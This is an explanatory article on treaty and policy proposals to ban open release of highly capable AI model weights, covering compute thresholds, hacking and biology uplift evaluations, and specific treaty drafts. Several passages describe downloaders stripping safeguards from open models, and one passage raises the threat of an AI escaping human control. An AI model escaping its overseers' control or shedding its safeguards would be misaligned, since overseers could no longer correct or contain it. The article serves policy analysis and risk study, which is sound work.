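# International proposals to prohibit open release of AI models above capability thresholds

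## What are open weights, and what would banning their release mean?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Since 2023, safety organisations and scholars have drafted treaties and campaign plans that would stop developers from publishing the most capable of these models. Some drafts forbid publication, while others forbid training above a certain size so that no model over the limit exists to publish. As of December 2026, no treaty of either kind is in force.

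### What a developer publishes

The model behind a chatbot turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of numbers of its own, and turns the result back into text. The model's own numbers are its weights (in practice, "parameters" means the same thing), and they are set by training rather than chosen by engineers. The software that does the arithmetic is fairly short, and much of it is public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the weights has most of what that money paid for.

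The copy is a file, sometimes a huge one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, which rough compression reduces to 1.4. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home, a single machine with a consumer graphics card has almost no chance of running the model. So anyone can download it, but not everyone can run it at home. A university or company can run it on its own or rented machines, and much smaller open-weight models do run on personal devices.

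Most people use AI through a company's service, either in an app or through software that sends requests to an API (application programming interface, a channel between programs). A model offered this way is called closed, because the weights stay on the company's computers and users only send and receive content such as text or images. Some companies also let customers adapt a closed model to their own needs without giving them the weights. A release ban would allow all of this but prohibit releasing the weights file itself.

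People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, under a licence that lets others use and change it freely. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Few models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none supplied the information about training data that the definition asks for. A ban on publishing weights would cover both fully open models and those released only as weights, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it.

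Moonshot's experience suggests one commercial reason for a company to give away an expensive model. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own computers. Users want the weights for other reasons, such as adapting a model to a minority language or keeping medical records off an outside company's server.

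### How training works, and how to measure it

Training starts with nearly random weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text, and an algorithm compares the guess with the real token and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the guess. This process is called pre-training when it is repeated over trillions of tokens, and it has traditionally taken most of the computation used in training.

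Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It teaches the model to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, and increasingly to work through long tasks by trial and error. It can add a lot of ability. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, with gains in every domain and no new base model. A rule that counted only pre-training would treat the two as the same model.

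Fine-tuning is post-training on a narrower set of examples, such as legal drafts. Outsiders can do it too once they have the weights, for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by simple averaging, and needs little or no training. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This does not require the teacher's weights, so a closed model can teach an open one. A model made from another in any of these ways is called a derivative model.

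The usual measure of training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training requires per weight for each token. As a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error takes about four more operations.

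*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the paper on an earlier Moonshot model, reports 32 billion "activated" parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. Training compute is therefore about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has a trillion parameters in all, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only a small part of it. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too much. That mistake would put the model above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, when it is actually below it.

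A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they actually reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, sets out both methods and suggests checking one against the other. The Commission's guidance has worked examples of each, two of which appear in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In one, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the rule of thumb. In the other, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at roughly half their top speed. At that rate, the Kimi K2 run would need about 1.7 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 2,000 chips. Draft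 treaties measure a cluster's size in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match its speed.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users. Removal does little to stop a determined user, who needs only one copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

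A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them, and it also loses much of its ability to correct the model and monitor its use. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and products that others have built on the old weights keep the flaw. A company can also check the requests that reach its servers for signs of an attack, but it can't see requests to a model running on someone else's machine. Licences are a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models in China, which the licence expressly prohibited.

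A closed model can be withdrawn after its release. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable and Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). No government could have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already saved to disk.

A weak model can stay online forever without causing harm. But because open release is irreversible, the developer has to be right about the model's abilities on the day of publication, including abilities that other people's post-training might bring out later. Irreversibility also means that any new rule arrives after many models are already out, so drafters have to decide whether to exempt them, which lawyers call grandfathering.

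### A ban, a cap or a duty to test

Three kinds of rule come up often and are easy to confuse. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, about thirty times the compute used to train Kimi K2, and then publish the weights.

A training cap of 10^25 FLOP would prohibit a company from training a model with more compute than that. A release ban would let the company train the model, use it and sell access to it, but not publish its weights. A duty to test before release would let the company train the model and publish the weights if it first tests the model for dangerous abilities.

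Whether someone prefers a release ban or a training cap depends largely on what they fear. A release ban directly addresses the risk that strangers will use a published model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it leaves the rest of the industry alone. However, it does not stop theft. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen model weights, but they doubted that data centres could hold off the most sophisticated attackers. Keeping the weights private also only partly addresses the risk that a very capable model might escape its own developer's control. A training cap addresses both theft and loss of control because the model is never trained, but it also rules out closed models above the cap, along with whatever good they would have done.

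The duty to test is the mildest of the three and the only one that closely resembles current law. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. Exceeding the threshold does not in itself bar the developer from publishing the model. A duty to test is light if the developer only has to record a bad result, but it becomes a conditional ban on release if a failed test blocks publication. Özcan and colleagues recommend something close to the stricter version, allowing open release only where there is credible evidence that the developer can keep the risks under control.

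Someone also has to decide what the test measures. One option that seems fair to developers is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

Each rule also needs a threshold, and drafters have two main ways to set one. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP. Developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it, but it is only a rough measure of danger, because better methods keep getting more ability out of the same computation. A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, as established by tests or expert judgement. It is closer to what people care about, but harder to know in advance.

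### How a treaty binds

The argument for a treaty is that a national ban does not stop the same weights from being published on a foreign server. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, calls the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest" because the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are released.

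A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and they agree in stages. Governments first negotiate a text and sign it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the ground rules for treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it usually does not have to carry the treaty out yet. It takes on that obligation when it ratifies the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound. In the United States, ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

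Even then, the treaty takes effect only when the conditions in its text are met. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took effect in 1997, four years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by 44 specific states, and it has never taken effect because several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. An AI treaty that required both countries to ratify would let either one block it, but a treaty that required neither could take effect without them and change very little.

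Treaties also bind states, but most publishers of AI models are companies. If China had joined the treaty and failed to stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from releasing a forbidden model, China would be in breach, not Moonshot. Each party (a state bound by the treaty) therefore has to pass national laws that ban and punish what the treaty prohibits, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of its members.

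A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Non-parties would weaken a ban on releasing model weights even more, because a bomb stays in the country that built it unless someone ships it, while people in member states can download weights from a public website hosted elsewhere.

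A release ban would depend heavily on the few countries that produce the strongest open-weight models, currently China first and the United States second. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, publishes. It scored 337 points, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest American open-weight model, with 323 points, was Ergo, and Amazon had published the weights two days earlier.

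## How dangerous is it to publish a highly capable model?

A high score on a general index does not make a model dangerous, so supporters of a release ban need evidence that open-weight models can do serious damage and that people could do more harm with them than without them. There is fairly good evidence that the models can do serious damage through hacking, but much less evidence that they increase the harm people can do. The largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

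### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, measured as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

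AISI tested two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It first gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or a website, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while eight would normally take a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released in February. The gap between their release dates gives the lower figure of four months.

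The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack, starting from first access. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. V4-Pro did worse. AISI has only a few ranges and treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks. The ranges also have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so a model that does well on one might still fail against a well-defended company. However, AISI thinks the open-weight models' scores are slightly too low because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

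Price matters too. At advertised rates, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets might well prefer a somewhat weaker model that costs about a seventieth as much.

The estimate covers hacking only, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range of four to eight months, based on outside data. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much more capable the closed models are. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open-weight models AISI tested in July had caught up with closed models from before those jumps, so the results could not show how long open models would take to match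 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. It beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, but the gain over K3 took about three months.

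AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model with no safeguards. If the gap is four months, an organisation that takes six months to update its systems will be too late.

### What can developers do before release?

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of such altered versions on Hugging Face. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but Kimi K3 never refused to help the British and American testers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind the best closed models in ability but much further behind in safety.

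A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies this as one of two especially important precautions. The other is to give outside auditors full access to the model so that they can measure what it could do after someone has modified it, which ordinary question-and-answer testing cannot show. AISI also suggests releasing a model in stages, with a pause at each stage to see how people use it.

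The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the team first removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, which was 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier model to recheck the flagged documents from the final stage and restore those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

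The team then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons research but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare a list of possible answers, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The protection from filtering lasted through all 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times longer than protection added in post-training.

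This is a real improvement, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small amount, and that someone able to do this much training could probably do more. They expect the lack of good training material to be the bigger obstacle. They also found that a filtered model could answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web, although someone who can find the passage can also read it without a model. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The models were also small and weak even by the standards of 2025, so it is unclear how well the method would work on one four hundred times larger, like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

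Moonshot tried something similar at that size when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that Moonshot did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 81% for the released version. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

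The effect was probably so modest for two reasons. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so the cuts presumably did not remove anything K3 had already learned. Hacking is also hard to separate from programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons may be like that, but the ability to spot a mistake in a program is not.

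### Do models help people do harm?

A model's test score shows what the model can do, not what someone could achieve with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best biology experiment on this question. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory. At random, 77 of them were given the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 were given only the internet. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus.

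Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

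AI may still have made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a large effect. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed. But the trial does make it unlikely that these models could turn these beginners into competent virologists in two months.

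The trial ran from June to August 2025, which limits what it can show about a model published today. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. These were all closed models, but the researchers used versions without the usual safety filters, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology, as they do in general, they passed the trial's models in the first half of 2026. Some of the problems that held participants back may have eased since the trial. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. Participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

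The trial was easier than a real attempt would be in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

AI helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for beginners with only the internet. On some tests, the beginners with AI matched or beat experts. AI probably helped less in the laboratory because work there depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The need for these skills is reassuring for now, but it protects less against people who already have laboratory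 training, and neither experiment tested such people.

Open release probably makes the most difference to small groups. A government can train its own model or hire specialists, but a criminal gang or terrorist cell usually can't. Such a group could use a closed model, but the company might notice and close the account. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has been studying this problem since August 2025. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out a project to map how malicious actors might obtain AI capabilities, and then to judge whether existing arms control and non-proliferation agreements could help. In November 2026 the institute published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which describes a growing risk as open-weight models spread among malicious non-state actors, and policy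 that has not kept pace with the technology.

### The marginal-risk argument

Opponents of restrictions say a regulator should judge a new model by its marginal risk. If an attacker could do as much damage with a search engine, a closed model or an earlier open-weight model, banning the new model prevents no harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

Developers already reason this way. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. It trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks, to see how bad the result would be. According to Transformer, OpenAI decided that the model did not pose "substantially" greater danger, and published it. Moonshot could make a similar case for K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on the hacking test. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro gave hackers little they did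 not already have, at least on this measure. The version without the cuts scored 90.5%, which would have set a new high.

This comparison helps Moonshot only because DeepSeek published first. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 52 points more than Kimi K3, and once it was out, any developer could publish a model nearly as good at hacking and call the added risk small. Low marginal risk is therefore a reason not to single out one developer, but a much weaker reason to let all of them keep publishing such models, because together they determine what is already available.

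Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would make the world less safe, because Chinese models would spread in place of American ones and might be more dangerous. This is a good objection to a ban by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that also binds China. Such a treaty would be far harder to reach.

Another argument against a ban is that it is too early. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, predicts that open release of highly capable models will not last, but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It argues that smaller attacks will give warning of larger ones, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. It adds that most people who attempt bioterrorism are bad at it, since the median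 attack in Wikipedia's list killed nobody. The post expects the first serious hack or AI-assisted poisoning to frighten governments into acting long before anything worse happens. Until then, people would keep the benefits of open-weight models, including some independence from a few large companies.

The post presents an AI that tries to escape human control as the greater concern, since a clever one would give no warning. But it argues that open-weight models pose a limited threat of this kind because closed models will be about six months ahead. Those closed models can help people prepare if developers learn to make them safe, and will be the more pressing danger if developers don't.

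Astral Codex Ten also gives what it considers the best counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attack while AI's help is still modest, and the first warning could then be a catastrophe. The post argues in response that better tools would probably lead to more attempts, and that hacking alone would be enough to get people's attention.

Open release is permanent, so a ban that follows the first attack leaves the attacker's model in circulation. This may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders can fix the flaws that an old model can find, which makes the model less useful over time. But a new vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software update, and a model that could really help someone make a dangerous virus would still be able to do so years later. Waiting for a warning is therefore much riskier with biological weapons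 than with hacking, even though the evidence that current models can help is stronger for hacking.

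## Which proposals would stop open release, and how are they worded?

Most of the proposals that would stop open release do so by limiting training, and do not mention release itself. The clearest calls to forbid publication come from policy plans, not treaty texts. If a model already exists, a treaty that bans its "transfer" or "possession" covers downloaded copies, while one that bans only "training" does not.

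### A treaty that bans possession as well as training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest complete treaty drafts. Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the London AI company Conjecture and later led the campaign group ControlAI, wrote it with the policy researcher Akash Wasil. The draft borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

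The first paragraph of Article II requires every state that joins the treaty to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. The prohibition applies to armies as well as companies. The words "weights" and "open source" do not appear in the treaty, but the prohibited activities probably include open release. A company that posts a model for download transfers it to everyone who takes a copy, and each of those people then possesses it. A national law based on this clause could therefore apply to the developer, the hosting site and a student who saved the file on a laptop, whereas a ban on release alone would apply only to whoever published the weights.

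In theory, the ban on possession also covers releases from countries outside the treaty. If a company in a non-member state posted a forbidden model, members could not punish the company, but they would still have to forbid their own residents to keep or use it. The drawback is that governments would have to police what people store on private computers.

Article I defines nine terms, including "compute" and "whistleblower", but not "transfer" or "possession". Its six alternative definitions of artificial intelligence leave unclear whether a file of weights is an AI "system". A state that wanted to protect its developers could argue that the file is not a system because it does nothing without software and a computer. This argument looks weak, because the threshold depends on the computation used to develop the system, and that computation produces the weights. One more sentence in Article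 I would remove the doubt.

A separate paragraph of Article II bans the development and use of human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation went into them. It does not mention distribution, so someone who built a human-level model below the compute threshold would be breaking the rules, but someone who only passed on a copy might not be.

Models somewhat below the Moratorium Threshold would remain legal, but anyone who develops or uses one must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. No clause forbids publishing such a model, but open release would make these conditions hard to meet, because information security is partly meant to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights. The duty also falls on users, so everyone who ran a downloaded copy might have to prove that they were following the rules.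 A government could apply these requirements strictly enough to end open release for models far below the cap, or it might accept a licence agreement as sufficient. Article XI also allows states to add stricter rules of their own.

Miotti seems to have had closed models in mind. Article IV requires states to prepare plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and its example is withdrawing API access, which would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

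The treaty's members would meet at least once a year in Geneva and would promise to negotiate an agency, which could then enforce the limits, adjust them and study powerful AI. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force. Miotti and Wasil's companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposes starting with national caps on training, led by the United States and the United Kingdom. The first country to adopt a cap would draft the treaty. A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would enforce the global cap.

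### MIRI's drafts have no clause on publishing weights

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has produced two versions of a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), was published that November. Both have fifteen articles on the same subjects in the same order, and both ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2 used about three times that much compute, so under either version Moonshot could not have trained the model, let alone published it.

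Neither version has an article on publishing weights. Article I forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence, and publishing a superintelligent model would surely count as deploying it. But the drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is a much higher threshold than the training cap. Article VIII forbids publishing certain research on methods of building AI, but it does not cover finished models.

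The later articles don't prohibit open release either. Article XIII lets the treaty's technical staff test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits need to change, but it doesn't let them block the release of a model that performs alarmingly well. It also denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it doesn't stop an owner from giving a model away. Article XIV covers amendments. Article XV requires a state that leaves the treaty to show that it can no longer train or deploy systems above the thresholds, but there is no matching ban on deployment for states that stay.

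Both drafts define "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, and they allow the treaty's staff to elaborate the list of such activities over time. The staff might stretch the list to cover publication, but a state that objected would have a good case, because the articles that spell out these activities concern training, chips and research.

The omission makes sense because a treaty that prevents dangerous models from being trained doesn't need to regulate their release. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained such a model. Once one exists, they argue, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures.

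But the reasoning does not cover closed models that already exist. If an American company trained a model above the cap before the agreement took effect and kept the weights private, the MIRI drafts would not stop it from publishing those weights later. They would only forbid the company to train a larger successor and limit further post-training of the old model. Miotti's treaty would prevent the release, because it bans the transfer and possession of any system above its threshold, regardless of when it was trained.

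This was a smaller problem when MIRI wrote the drafts. Scher and colleagues thought that, as of August 2025, running the existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Companies have since trained much stronger closed models, including Mythos Preview, which is much better at hacking than earlier models. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep such models closed, since no competitor could legally train a replacement. But a treaty would normally not rely on that incentive, and a government that cared about misuse would want the treaty to require this explicitly.

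Developers could also keep publishing new models below the cap, and those models could become more capable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on training compute does not pause progress in data and algorithms. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms and lowering the thresholds when necessary. Its proposal has no separate rule on release that would apply if those measures failed.

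MIRI does address open weights outside the articles. In its commentary on Article IV, it accepts that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. In an appendix on what governments can do now, it recommends that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and for testing, aimed at the risk of biological and other weapons of mass destruction. This one-line recommendation is more modest than a treaty, but it is the closest MIRI's text comes to a policy on release.

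### From a world agency to a council of two

The two MIRI versions differ mainly in who makes the decisions. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the bodies that oversee nuclear and chemical treaties. All members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. A fifteen-member Executive Council would hold day-to-day power. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and ten other members from around the world would be elected for two-year terms. The council would decide most matters by majority, and no country would have a veto.

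The November version replaces the agency with a coalition led by an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto a decision by the coalition's technical staff. Other countries may join the coalition, suggest changes and, if invited, speak at some meetings. The council could admit more members, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies, and they expect that the two together could persuade or pressure nearly all other countries to join the coalition.

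The change would greatly affect any later attempt to add a release ban. Under the earlier version, the council could adjust the thresholds by majority, but a new ban on publication would presumably need a treaty amendment, which any single member could block. Under the November version, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. The United States and China could therefore forbid open release for every member without the other members' consent. But if China wanted to protect its open-weight companies, it could veto a ban, however many other countries supported one.

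The versions also differ on medium-sized training runs, which fall below the cap but are large enough for the treaty to require a report in advance. In the earlier version, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can give itself more time. In the November version, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either may refuse or demand changes. A Chinese company that wanted to train a medium-sized open-weight model would therefore need an American official's signature. The text does not list a promise to keep the weights private among the things an inspector can demand, but it does not rule one out. Inspectors could end up restricting open release indirectly, case by case and perhaps not very fairly.

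Under the earlier version, the agency would keep reports of training runs confidential unless it found a violation, so states would learn less about each other's work. Under the later version, the information goes to the United States and China so that each can check on the other. That suits two governments that do not trust each other, but it gives a third country with its own AI companies, such as France, a reason to hesitate.

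Both MIRI and Miotti intend the cap to end eventually. Miotti's agency could lift it after finding compelling evidence that people can build and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest several conditions, including a long record of success in making AI systems reliable and "strong misuse and proliferation controls". Without those controls, developers could train larger models once governments raised the cap, and publish them too. Finke reviewed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the treaty would end. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A training cap therefore leaves the rule on open release to be written later.

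### Calls to forbid publication

The clearest call for a release ban came from Gladstone AI, a small American company that briefs government officials on AI. The US State Department commissioned its action plan, published in early 2024, but did not endorse it. The plan urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. It also recommended a legal limit on training compute. Gladstone AI wanted the United States to adopt safeguards at home first and build them into international law later.

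*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan from October 2024, starts by restricting development rather than release. Its first aim is to prevent superintelligence from being built for twenty years. Miotti wrote the plan with Tolga Bilge and two others.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to training the strongest models, does not mention weights or open release in the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal. It calls for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency that would approve new training runs above a certain size. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee of its safety.

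The agency would also approve "deployments" after testing each model for dangerous capabilities. If posting weights online counts as deployment, developers would need the agency's permission to publish, which amounts to conditional release. But "deployment" more naturally means putting a model into service, so a company could argue that it had only shared a file and that whoever ran the model was deploying it. If the agency accepted this argument, it would regulate closed models more strictly than open ones. PauseAI could avoid this by adding a few words to its definition.

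Another part of PauseAI's proposal, which would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their AI systems, might discourage open release more. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, yet would be liable for every copy, including copies that others had altered. Few companies could insure against that. PauseAI presents the measure as a stronger incentive for developers to make models safe, and lists it among ways to slow AI down. For open-weight developers, it could come close to a ban without being worded as one.

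### Release on conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would set a compute threshold above which developers face audits of their models, information security and risk management. Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, and Samuel Martin is an independent researcher. The treaty would not ban large training runs outright. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

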